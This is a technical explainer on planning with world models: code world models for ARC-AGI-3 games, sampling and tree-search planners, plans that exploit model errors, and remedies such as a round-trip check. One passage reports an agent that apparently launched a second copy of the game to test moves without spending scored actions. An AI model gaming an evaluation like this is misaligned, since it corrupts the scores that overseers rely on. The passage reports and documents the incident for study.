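The agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games when Gemini chose its moves directly. The researchers had invented four of the ten games. In the five games without hidden information, the agent played about as well as one that planned with the game's true code. The clearest failure was gin rummy. The program still failed about a fifth of its tests after 500 calls to the language model, probably because the game's scoring has many stages. The agent still matched or beat Gemini at gin rummy, but only because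 Gemini played so badly, often forfeiting.

Meta uses the name "code world model" for a language model that predicts what code will do, not for a world model written as a program. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained a language model with 32 billion parameters on records of running Python code, including more than 120 million functions. It learned to predict the values of a program's variables after each line. Li and colleagues distinguish between using a language model as the world model and using it to write one, and CWM is the first kind. CWM can mispredict what code will do, whereas a computer runs a program model exactly as written, so any errors come from the code.

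### A benchmark that counts real actions

The largest tests of program models so far use ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games appear on a 64 × 64 grid and come without instructions, like the small game above. Each has several levels that combine its rules in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), a study of another agent that writes programs, 25 games are public and the other 110 are reserved for official tests and a competition.

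The score compares how many actions the agent takes with how many people take when playing for the first time. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a larger number, a, it gets (h/a)² of the credit, so an agent that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit.

Only actions in the real game count against the agent's score, not anything it does inside a program. The small game has 16,384 possible sequences of seven moves. An agent could try them all in its program without losing any credit, but a few failed attempts in the real game could lose it most of the score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, argues that counting actions also measures risk, because an agent that acts less is less exposed to hazards.

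This resembles situations where an agent can compute freely but should act sparingly, except that a fatal move counts the same as any other in the score. After losing, the agent uses one action to reset the level and tries again, so no error is permanent.

### Planning in code on 25 games

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested the full procedure on the public games. The agent, OpenAI's Codex, filled in templates for three programs: one for the game's rules, one to reconstruct the state and draw the screen, and one to plan. It was told to replay all earlier attempts after each change and correct any mismatch. A controller kept prompting it to simplify the code by replacing special cases with general rules. A *plan executor* then carried out plans in the game, compared each screen with the prediction, and stopped at the first difference.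 The agent could bypass the executor by sending moves directly to the game.

The agent had one run per game, with a limit of about 1,500 actions per level. With GPT-5.5, it solved 15 of the 25 games completely and scored 58.12% on average. With GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and scored 41.29%. Outages or usage limits cut short seven of the GPT-5.5 runs, so the 58.12% may be somewhat too low.

Results varied widely between games and runs. The GPT-5.5 agent scored 100% on five games but used 1,586 actions on the first level of another without solving it. On one game, the weaker GPT-5.4 scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 57.80%. Rodionov suggests the agent sometimes commits to a wrong program early and keeps refining it instead of considering a different explanation. Possible remedies include keeping several competing programs and choosing actions that would distinguish between them.

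In an earlier version of the test environment, one agent appears to have started a second copy of the game and tested moves in it without using up scored actions. The copy would have been a perfect simulator. Rodionov prevented this and discarded the results from that version.

### Does the agent need a program at all?

The May study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show which parts of the procedure helped. Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), from July, compares four versions of a simpler agent. The first only has to keep a written description of the game. The second must also maintain a program, the third gets prompts to simplify it, and the fourth gets templates and tools for exact replay as well. Each version played the same 25 games once with each of two language models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table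 gives average scores in percent:

| Language model and effort | Description only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program by itself lowered the score in three of the four settings, perhaps because maintaining the program took effort away from solving the game. The version with replay scored highest in all four. If all four versions were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256, so the benefit is probably real. Its size is uncertain, since the lead over the description-only version ranged from 2 to 13 points and each game was played only once per setting. The replay version also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens,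 weighted by price. A better language model or more reasoning often made a larger difference.

A follow-up with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol compared only the first and last versions. At extra-high effort, the description-only agent scored 92.3% and the agent with replay scored 99.0%. At maximum effort, the scores were 96.0% and 98.8%, and both agents completed all 183 levels. The description-only agent used 10,111 actions and the agent with replay used 7,758, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so its training data may have included information about them.

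The July study shows that a strong coding agent can do very well on these games without maintaining a program. It doesn't show that code is unnecessary, because the description-only agent could still write and run short scripts. The replay version's advantage may come partly from its templates, and the study didn't test replay without simplification.

The most important omission for checking plans is the last step of the procedure. The replay version's files included the plan executor, but the prompts never mentioned it. The study mainly tested whether comparing a program with past observations improves play, and it provides little evidence about the value of stopping at the first wrong prediction.

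### From under 1% to 99.9%

In official tests on private games in March 2026, the best leading language model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize figures relayed by the blogger ddxgz. Rodionov's agent scored 58% with GPT-5.5, but it played the public games, which are easier, and had files, Python and hours of computing time per game. The program model can't account for the whole gap, since the description-only agent did just as well with GPT-5.5 at the same effort.

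Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with two extra settings chosen by OpenAI. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where the language model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, which also preserves their hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

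ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, writing the rules in logical form and inventing its own shorthand. The strongest language models may therefore build something like a program model without being told to. People can inspect such a model only if it is in the agent's notes rather than in the hidden reasoning that the adapted setup preserves.

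### Programs that fit the record and are still wrong

A successful replay shows only that the program agrees with the recorded transitions. In the small game, "red always blocks", "yellow opens red" and "yellow kills" all pass, but they predict different results for actions the agent hasn't tried. Prompts to simplify the program may favour the first rule because it is the shortest, but a short program isn't necessarily correct.

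*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured the harm from one missing rule in a small chess variant. Under this rule, the player with more pieces wins if both generals survive to move 100. The rule decides about 2.5% of random games but around half of games between competent players. Like the grid robot's slides, an event this rare can easily be missing from a short record. In 40 random games, the number recorded in the experiment, there is about a 36% chance that the rule decides none of them.

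GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from rules that left out the tiebreak. Nine passed the replay test, all in cases where the tiebreak had decided none of the recorded games. Agents that planned with these nine programs scored 34.5% against an opponent that planned with the true rules, where equal players would score about 50%. A similar program with only this rule missing was right on more than 98% of the states its planner visited, so high average accuracy was a poor indicator of whether a program was missing the rule.

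More examples of the tiebreak didn't fix the problem. The language model could turn written rules into code, but it never worked out the missing rule from the recorded games. Agents in the ARC-AGI-3 studies did work out unstated rules, so the failure probably reflects a limit of this procedure, which allowed at most five rounds of repair, rather than a limit of language models in general.

Choosing better games to record can help more than adding random ones. In another game, built to expose this weakness, a faulty program for inferring hidden information passed a test on 2,000 random games. Replacing one of them with a game played by a competent planner revealed the fault. That planner used the true rules, which an agent exploring an unknown environment doesn't have.

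### Noisy and very large environments

Exact replay assumes that an action always has the same result in the same state. If the grid robot crosses the wet square ten times and slides into the pit once, no deterministic program can reproduce all ten crossings. The program has to give probabilities, and the test has to measure how likely the recorded results are under them. This test is much less decisive than exact replay. For example, one slide in ten crossings is only about 1.2 times as likely with a true risk of 10% as with a risk of 5%.

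Lehrach and colleagues handle dice and shuffled cards by treating chance as an extra player whose moves can appear in the record. This works because people can see what the dice showed. The method is harder to apply to a robot that slips, because the robot usually can't record the exact patch of water that caused the slip.

Large, detailed observations are also harder for a program to reproduce. An ARC-AGI-3 screen has 4,096 cells, each with one of a few colours, so a program can reproduce it exactly. A robot's camera image has far more pixels, and their values change slightly even when nothing moves. Another system would first have to turn each image into a list of objects, and any mistakes it made would be recorded as facts about the environment.

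Complicated physics is hard to write as a program, even when the state is a list of numbers. In tests by Dainese and colleagues, the language model Llama 3 couldn't produce a complete program that ran for either of two simulated humanoid robots. GPT-4 Turbo could, but its programs for continuous control were mostly inaccurate. Dainese and colleagues suggest letting the program call an existing physics engine, so that the language model only has to write the rules the engine doesn't cover.

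## Searching for a plan, and plans that work only in the model

A planner usually tries many plans in the world model and keeps the ones with the best predicted outcomes. Trying more plans raises the chance of finding a good one, but also of finding one that the model is wrong about.

### Ways to search for a plan

Suppose a robot has to push a box to a mark 1.5 metres away, and its plan is a single number x, the length of the push in metres. The world model predicts that the box will move x metres, so the search looks for the x that minimises the predicted squared error, (x − 1.5)². Real plans contain many more numbers (50 in DINO-WM's block-pushing task), but the search procedures are the same.

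*Random sampling* draws some plans at random, rolls out each one and returns the plan with the lowest predicted cost. If the planner draws −0.8, 0.1, 0.4, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, it returns 1.6.

The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) uses each batch of samples to decide where to draw the next:

1. For each number in the plan, start with a normal distribution, usually with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Draw a batch of plans from these distributions, often 300.
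3. Roll out every plan and calculate its predicted cost.
4. Keep the best plans, often 30. These are the *elites*.
5. Replace each mean and standard deviation with those of the elites.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, often 30 times, and return the final means as the plan.

Of the six pushes above, CEM keeps 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 as its three elites. It then draws the next batch from a distribution with mean 1.3 and standard deviation 0.24, so almost all the new pushes lie near the mark.

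*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) takes a weighted average of the samples. A plan with predicted cost c gets a weight proportional to

exp(−c / τ)

where τ, the temperature, sets how strongly the average favours cheap plans. For the six pushes, τ = 0.1 gives a new mean of 1.45 and τ = 1 gives 1.18. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes this soft weighting as the main difference from CEM, although its own version first discards all but the best samples and then weights those.

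*Gradient-based planning* starts from one plan and calculates how the predicted cost would change if each number in the plan changed slightly. It then moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the cost. For a push of 0.4 metres, the slope of the cost is 2 × (0.4 − 1.5) = −2.2, so a step size of 0.1 lengthens the push to 0.62 metres. The method works only if the model is differentiable, as neural networks are.

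None of these methods is best on every task. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) compared four planners at their default settings on four simulated tasks. CEM did best on two tasks, and iCEM, a variant with smoother random actions, did best on the other two. Gradient-based planning was roughly 50 times faster than CEM. The source of the samples can matter more than the method. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) gave every planner 9,000 model evaluations. On three long tasks, plain random sampling was the best or close to the best when it drew from a set of learned skills instead of raw actions.

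*Monte Carlo tree search* suits problems where the agent picks from a list of actions, such as the moves in chess. The planner builds a tree of possible futures, and each simulation adds to it:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current state, follow the most promising action at each step until the path leaves the tree.
2. **Expand.** Use the world model to predict the next state, and add it to the tree.
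3. **Evaluate.** Estimate how good this state is, with a learned value function or by playing on to the end.
4. **Back up.** Add the estimate to the running average of every action on the path.

In AlphaZero and MuZero, the most promising action is roughly the one with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the action's average result so far, P is a learned guess at how good it is, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all actions in that state, and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1, move A has Q = 0.6, P = 0.7 and 20 tries, and move B has Q = 0.5, P = 0.3 and 4 tries. A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.79, so the next simulation tries B, even though its average is lower. When the simulations run out, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often. This gives some protection against error, because a move with one lucky estimate can't win.

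Language-model agents usually consider far fewer plans. They propose a few actions, simulate and score each one, and take the action with the highest score, as WebDreamer does on web pages. If the same language model proposes, simulates and scores the actions, repeating the simulation and averaging the scores removes some random variation, but if the model is wrong about the website, that error will affect every repetition. These agents can also use tree search. RAP, one of the methods Li and colleagues cover, runs Monte Carlo tree search over states that a language model predicts.

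### Choosing a plan and vetoing one

A planner can choose the best of several plans as long as the model ranks them correctly, but a rule that vetoes a single plan needs the prediction itself to be right. Suppose three routes have true risks of 3%, 6% and 9%, and the model halves every risk. The planner still picks the safest route. But a rule that refuses any route with a risk above 2% would let that route through, because its predicted risk is 1.5%. A planner that only chooses among plans will also return one even when all of them are terrible.

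The loss from choosing wrongly has a simple limit. Let e be the true cost of a plan minus its predicted cost. If the planner chooses plan A when plan B is really the best, A's predicted cost must be no higher than B's. It follows that

true cost of A − true cost of B ≤ e(A) − e(B)

An error that affects both plans equally cancels out. The limit also depends only on the plans the planner considers, which may differ greatly from the recorded data. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves a related result, in which the planner's loss depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost across those plans. For the same reason, *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) argues that a low average error on recorded runs doesn't guarantee good planning.

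### Why the winning plan looks too good

Suppose 300 plans all have a true value of zero, and the model's predictions of those values have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each prediction is right on average, but the highest of the 300 predictions is about 2.9 too high on average. With 10 plans, the highest is about 1.5 too high, and with 9,000 it is about 3.8 too high.

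This bias can make a veto almost useless. If a rule accepts any plan with a predicted value above 2, a randomly chosen plan from this group has a 2.3% chance of passing, the best of 10 has a 21% chance, and the best of 300 has a 99.9% chance. A threshold that works for plans examined one at a time can therefore fail when a planner has already selected the plan by its prediction. Scoring the winner again with a second model helps if that model's errors are independent of the first's, because the planner has not selected the plan for those errors. Two models trained on the same data won't be fully independent, so rescoring with such a model removes only part of the bias.

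Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this bias in business decisions. Their simplest case, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, has three equally good options, and the apparent winner looks 0.85 standard deviations too good. The bias is smaller when some options really are better than others, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures confirms. If true values vary across plans with variance V and independent errors vary with variance E, the share of a predicted difference that is real is, on average,

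V / (V + E)

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment that moves surprisingly favourable estimates back towards what was plausible beforehand. When all the predictions are equally uncertain, the adjustment doesn't change how the plans rank, so it helps with rejecting a plan but not with choosing one.

Two features of real planners change these figures. Similar plans usually have similar errors, so 300 samples contain fewer than 300 independent chances to be wrong. But when the model underestimates the cost of some plans, CEM, MPPI and gradient-based planning concentrate the next round of search around those plans. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that the search can therefore keep returning to errors that are rare in the training data.

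### Missing fireballs and a ball that passed through a cup

By 2018, researchers had seen planners and trained controllers exploit flaws in learned models. In Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball game, some early controllers learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from shooting. They could also move in a way that made a fireball disappear as it formed, but neither trick worked in the real game.

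Ha and Schmidhuber could make the model's predictions more random by raising a temperature setting. They trained controllers at several temperatures and then tested them in the real game, where the longest possible survival was 2,100 time steps:

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
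| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which survives about 210 steps. At the lowest temperature, the model's monsters never fired, so that controller had little need to search for a flaw. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made flaws harder to exploit, but too much made the game too hard to learn.

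In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in agents that planned before each move. They trained models of five simulated bodies and planned with a version of CEM. In one task, a ball hangs from a cup on a string and the agent has to swing it into the cup. The planner often produced plans that passed the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model predicted collisions between ball and cup correctly in ordinary rollouts and failed only when the planner searched for a way around them. In another task, the planner found actions that made a humanoid float in midair.

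Lutter and colleagues also compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward it received. The planner rarely overestimated its reward with the true simulator, but often did with learned models. Test error poorly predicted this overestimation. Training the models on longer rollouts kept reducing the prediction error, but beyond a certain length it also reduced the agent's reward. In the cup task, the model doesn't need to predict exactly where the ball goes after a bounce, as long as it doesn't predict that the ball passes through the cup.

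### More search and worse plans

Gradient-based planning is particularly prone to this problem because it can follow the model's errors directly. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares a plan's predicted distance from the goal with its true distance in PointMaze, a simulated maze. As gradient-based planning continued, the predicted distance fell but the true distance didn't. With CEM, the two distances were almost the same.

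*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tracked a gradient-based planner from 720 starting states in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot. The first 10 steps of optimisation lowered the true error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps the true error was 23.4, but the gap between true and predicted error had grown from 8.6 to 16.7, so nearly all the later optimisation had lowered only the predicted error.

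Liu and colleagues then tested how well the same model could rank eight plans that started from the same state. When the plans came from recorded runs, the model picked the best one 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random guess. When the plans came from eight long gradient searches, it picked the best one 12% of the time, no better than chance. The search had selected plans for which the model's predictions no longer indicated which was better.

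CEM had a reputation for being fairly robust to model error. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by executing the planner's current plan after every iteration instead of only at the end. An adversarial example is an input optimised to make a neural network give a confident wrong answer, such as a pattern of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels as a cat. Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts it will reach the goal but it fails when executed.

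Their clearest case is DINO-WM's Wall task, in which an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. They ran CEM on 148 problems with its standard 300 samples. Its plans solved 56% of the problems after 11 iterations, 39% after the standard 30, and only 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, but the true cost began to rise after iteration 11. These figures are for a single search with no replanning.

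The formula for the real share of a predicted difference helps explain the decline. As CEM narrows its search, the remaining plans become more alike, so their true costs differ less, while the model's errors still vary. Tian and colleagues executed 50 of the sampled plans and found that 85% of a difference in predicted cost was real at iteration 10 but only 44% at iteration 20, so by then CEM was choosing mostly by model error.

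They repeated the test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The third and fourth columns give the final plan's success rate without and with the *round-trip check*, their proposed repair. The last column gives the share of problems that the final plan failed to solve but a plan from some iteration had solved.

| World model and task | Planner | Success alone | Success with check | Solved, then lost |
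|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 | 68% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 | 52% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 | 32% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 | 17% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 | 14% |
| LeWM, PushT | CEM | 0.82 | 0.81 | 8% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | CEM | 0.77 | 0.81 | 7% |
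| LeWM, TwoRoom | MPPI | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | CEM | 0.67 | 0.52 | 6% |
| DINO-WM, PushT | CEM | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. CEM lost none in PointMaze, which fits the result of Agrawal and colleagues, but it was less robust on other tasks.

The Wall task is an unusually bad case because its training data contains a mistake. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates, and the planner exploited the difference by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, CEM's success rose to 0.82 and the share of lost problems fell to 5%. The model's error on held-out data had looked normal, so an ordinary test wouldn't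 have revealed the mistake. Such data errors probably don't explain all the lost problems, because many were also lost on Cube and Reacher.

### Why the model can't spot its own bad plans

One remedy is to reject suspicious-looking plans after the planner finishes. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for detecting them, using problems that CEM had solved at an earlier iteration. They measured how often each score ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a working one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score would give 1.

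The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than guessing on both. The best of several other tests for unfamiliar predictions scored 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. Scores based on the planned actions reached 0.63 on Wall, where the bad plans often used unusually large actions, but no more than 0.56 on Cube.

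These scores fail because the planner has already selected plans with good predicted outcomes. The model predicts that a working plan and a failing one will both end in an ordinary-looking state close to the goal. Tian and colleagues could compare the two on the same problem in 61 cases on Wall and 21 on Cube, and the failing plan had the lower predicted cost in all of them. A person looking at a picture of the predicted final state would also have trouble telling which plan works.

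### The round-trip check, step by step

The round-trip check compares the actions in a plan with the movement in the predicted states. It works as follows:

1. Before any planning, train a small *inverse-dynamics network* on the recorded runs. It takes two consecutive latent states and estimates the actions that led from one to the other.
2. During planning, roll out each candidate plan through the world model as usual.
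3. Give the network each pair of consecutive predicted states, and read back the actions they imply.
4. Compare these with the actions in the plan. The average squared difference is the mismatch, r.
5. Add the mismatch to the predicted cost ĉ, so that the planner ranks plans by ĉ + λr.

The world models in these tests predict one state for every five actions, and two consecutive states aren't enough to determine all five. For example, moving right by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 ends in the same place as moving right by 3, 0, 0, 1 and 1. So the network estimates only their sum. In the TwoRoom task, a network trained this way explained 96% of the variation in the sums, while one that estimated the separate actions did no better than always guessing the average. An earlier method, ACID, compares the separate actions. Success on Wall was 0.64 with that target and 0.76 with the sums.

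The weight λ is β times the standard deviation of ĉ across the candidates, divided by the standard deviation of r. This puts ĉ and r on the same scale, so developers only have to choose β. Suppose a bad plan has a predicted cost of 0.2 and a mismatch of 0.9, and a good plan has a predicted cost of 0.5 and a mismatch of 0.1. Without the mismatch term, CEM ranks the bad plan higher. With λ = 0.5, the totals are 0.65 for the bad plan and 0.55 for the good one, so CEM ranks the good plan higher, as it would for any λ above 0.375.

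The check can miss some bad plans as long as it makes bad plans rank lower on average in each iteration, so that the search moves away from them. On Wall, it nearly doubled the success rate and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 10%, even with the faulty training data. The network took 4.5 minutes to train for Wall and 15 for Cube, and using it added 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time. When the agent could also replan, the check raised success on Cube from 0.70 to 0.81 but made almost no difference on Wall (0.88 and 0.89), partly because the standard procedure there already stops each search after 10 iterations.

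The check brought no significant gain on the six combinations that rarely lost problems, and success fell on five of them. It also helped little on Reacher, where the actions are forces on joints and their sum is a poorer guide to the resulting movement. The planner may also learn to exploit the check. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of iterations on Wall, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65, although it rose slightly on Cube. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that the errors of inverse-dynamics networks build up at the edges of the training data, where a planner may search.

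The check also can't catch a prediction that is wrong but consistent with the actions. If the model predicts that a ball moving upwards will pass smoothly through the bottom of a cup, the mismatch may be small because the movement matches the actions.

### Other remedies and their limits

Tian and colleagues compared the check with several alternatives. The table gives the success rate of CEM's final plan without replanning:

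| Remedy | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Three times as many samples | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Keep actions within the range of the data | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Stop early | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Penalise disagreement between five models | 0.61 | – | – |
| Round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Limiting the actions is easy, and it helped on Wall, where the planner was exploiting actions that were too large. It did not reduce lost problems on Cube, where only 3% of actions were out of range before the limit. The bad plans there combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicted wrongly.

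Stopping the search early needs no new network and saves computing time, but developers have to find the right iteration to stop at by executing plans on separate problems. The resulting plan also can't be better than the best one found by then.

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained separately for the same task. The planner can average their predictions, as the PETS method does. If the errors of five models were independent, averaging would reduce the winner's bias in the example with 300 plans from 2.9 to 1.3. If each pair's errors had a correlation of 0.5, the bias would fall only to 2.2. In the tests by Lutter and colleagues, an ensemble of models that each predict a single outcome doubled the reward in the cup task and raised it by up to 20% elsewhere. Ensembles helped more when the models predicted probabilities. Using more than five models added little, and ensembles didn't stop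 the planner from making the humanoid float.

The planner can also be *pessimistic* and add a penalty wherever the models disagree. MOReL and MOPO do this when training a policy from recorded data. The penalty works only if the models disagree when they are wrong, and they may not if they learned the same mistake from the same data. This could be why the ensemble on Wall, with its faulty positions, did worse than the round-trip check. A large penalty also rules out good but unfamiliar plans.

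The planner can also avoid generating unfamiliar plans instead of penalising them. Liu and colleagues trained a network to propose plans like those in recorded runs, given the current state and the goal, and used the world model only to choose among the proposals. In the robot maze, a single proposal succeeded 44.7% of the time. Choosing from a pool of proposals raised this to 78.7%, and taking five small gradient steps on each proposal before choosing raised it to 89.1%. A full gradient search succeeded 67.6% of the time and used about 26 times as much computation as the five-step version. In a test on one model, a little optimisation again worked better than a lot, with success rates of 84.0% with no gradient steps, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with twenty. The approach needs recorded runs that contain behaviour useful for the goal.

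Developers can also execute the planner's plans, record what happens and retrain the model on the results. Drawing on experience with real robots, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) recommend this in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, along with broad training data, shorter horizons and replanning. When Agrawal and colleagues tried it with gradient-based planning, retraining raised success in PointMaze from 68% to 88% but left it unchanged at 76% on PushT and 80% on Wall.

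They had more success by slightly changing the recorded states and actions in whatever direction most increased the model's error, then training the model to predict correctly despite the changes. Success rose to 98% in PointMaze, 92% on PushT and 96% on Wall. This training made the predicted cost change more smoothly with the actions, which left fewer false low points for gradient-based planning to find. Retraining on executed plans barely affected this smoothness, so that method may work better with planners that don't use gradients. It also requires the agent to carry out plans that may fail, which is acceptable in a simulator but can cause the harm the check is meant to prevent where errors are permanent.

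### Failures that have other causes

A plan can also fail because the search missed a better one. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed only the planner, keeping the same models, cost function and number of rollouts. The models read actions in blocks of five, but standard CEM draws the five separately, so they partly cancel out. This gives the block average a standard deviation of 0.45, about half the 0.89 in the PushT training data. Yin and colleagues instead drew one action for each block and repeated it five times. Over 1,188 episodes with three models, failures fell from 135 to 61, so at least 55% of the original failures were due to the planner rather than the model.

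This result is consistent with the finding that more search can make plans worse, because the new planner drew more useful samples without drawing more of them. Yin and colleagues also found that repeating actions lowered another planner's successes on PushT from 52 to 34 out of 96. That planner returns the single plan with the best predicted cost, whereas CEM returns the average of its elites. On 24 of the tasks, 35% of the planner's five-action movements were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% for CEM, because averaging the elites kept CEM's plans mostly within that range.

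The way an agent scores predictions can also be wrong. Agents like DINO-WM minimise the latent distance to the goal. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) found that in a task with two rooms, this distance tracked the true distance only loosely, and beyond a certain point it fell as the agent moved further from the goal. In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026), replacing the learned model with a perfect one slightly lowered success on TwoRoom. In one set of problems, the agent failed 16 with the perfect model but solved 11 of those with the learned one, possibly because the learned model's errors happened to offset the faulty score. A round-trip check or an ensemble can't fix a scoring method that gives the wrong outcome a better score.

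### A test to run on about 50 problems

Tian and colleagues' test can show whether a planner tends to abandon good plans for bad ones. It doesn't require any training or changes to the planner:

1. Collect about 50 problems, each with a start and a goal, and keep them separate from the problems used for the final evaluation.
2. Run the planner once on each problem with its usual settings, and save its current plan after every iteration.
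3. Execute every saved plan from the same starting state, and record whether it reaches the goal, its predicted cost and its true cost.
4. Count the problems that at least one saved plan solved. Then count how many of those the final plan fails.
5. Divide the second number by the first.

In the ten combinations that Tian and colleagues also tested on separate problems, the result was above 10% for every planner that needed repair and below 8% for the rest. Fifty problems are enough to reveal a serious fault but too few to reliably distinguish 8% from 14%. If a planner solves 40 problems at some point and loses 4, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 24%. If it loses 20, the interval is about 34% to 66%, so the planner clearly needs repair.

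The costs recorded in step 3 help explain a high result. If the predicted cost keeps falling while the true cost rises, the planner is exploiting the model. Developers can then stop the search earlier or add a round-trip check, and rerun the test. The calculation excludes problems that no saved plan solves, so a low result doesn't rule out a weak search or a faulty score.

The result can be misleading if the environment is random. Suppose every plan has a 50% chance of working, however long the planner searches. With 30 saved plans per problem, at least one will almost always succeed, and the final plan will fail half the time. The planner would appear to lose 50% of its problems, although its plans haven't become any worse. To avoid this, developers can execute each plan several times and count it as a solution only if it usually works.

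Running 30 iterations on each of 50 problems takes 1,500 executions, many of which will fail. Developers therefore need a simulator, or real tasks that they can reset and where failure does no lasting harm.

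## What a passed check proves

A passed check is evidence that the plan works in the world model. Whether it also works in the environment depends on how wrong the model can be at each step and how many steps the plan has. Mathematical results bound the damage these errors can cause, but only under assumptions that many real agents don't meet.

### How one-step errors add up

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps. A rollout of T steps is then entirely correct with probability 0.99ᵀ, which is 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100.

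A model's errors are rarely independent. A model may be right in 99% of situations and always wrong in the other 1%. It then correctly predicts every plan that avoids those situations and mispredicts every plan that enters one, however often the agent repeats the rollout. Planners tend to choose plans that enter those situations if the errors there make the plans look good. A rollout can also contain an error and still lead to the right decision, as when the model misplaces a box that the plan never touches.

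### The simulation lemma

The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002. It compares a policy's value in the environment, V, with its value in the model, V̂. Value means expected return, as in the grid example.

Let d be the worst-case one-step error. For a given state and action, take the set of next states whose probability the model gets most wrong, and measure the difference between the model's probability and the true one. The error d is the largest such difference over all states and actions. If the model gives the grid robot no chance of sliding when the true chance is 10%, d is at least 0.1. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model gets them right, the lemma is

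|V − V̂| ≤ γd / (1 − γ)²

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. It appears squared because the model can err at each of those steps, and each error can distort the rewards at all later steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that errors in predicting rewards are less serious because their effect doesn't grow with the square of the horizon.

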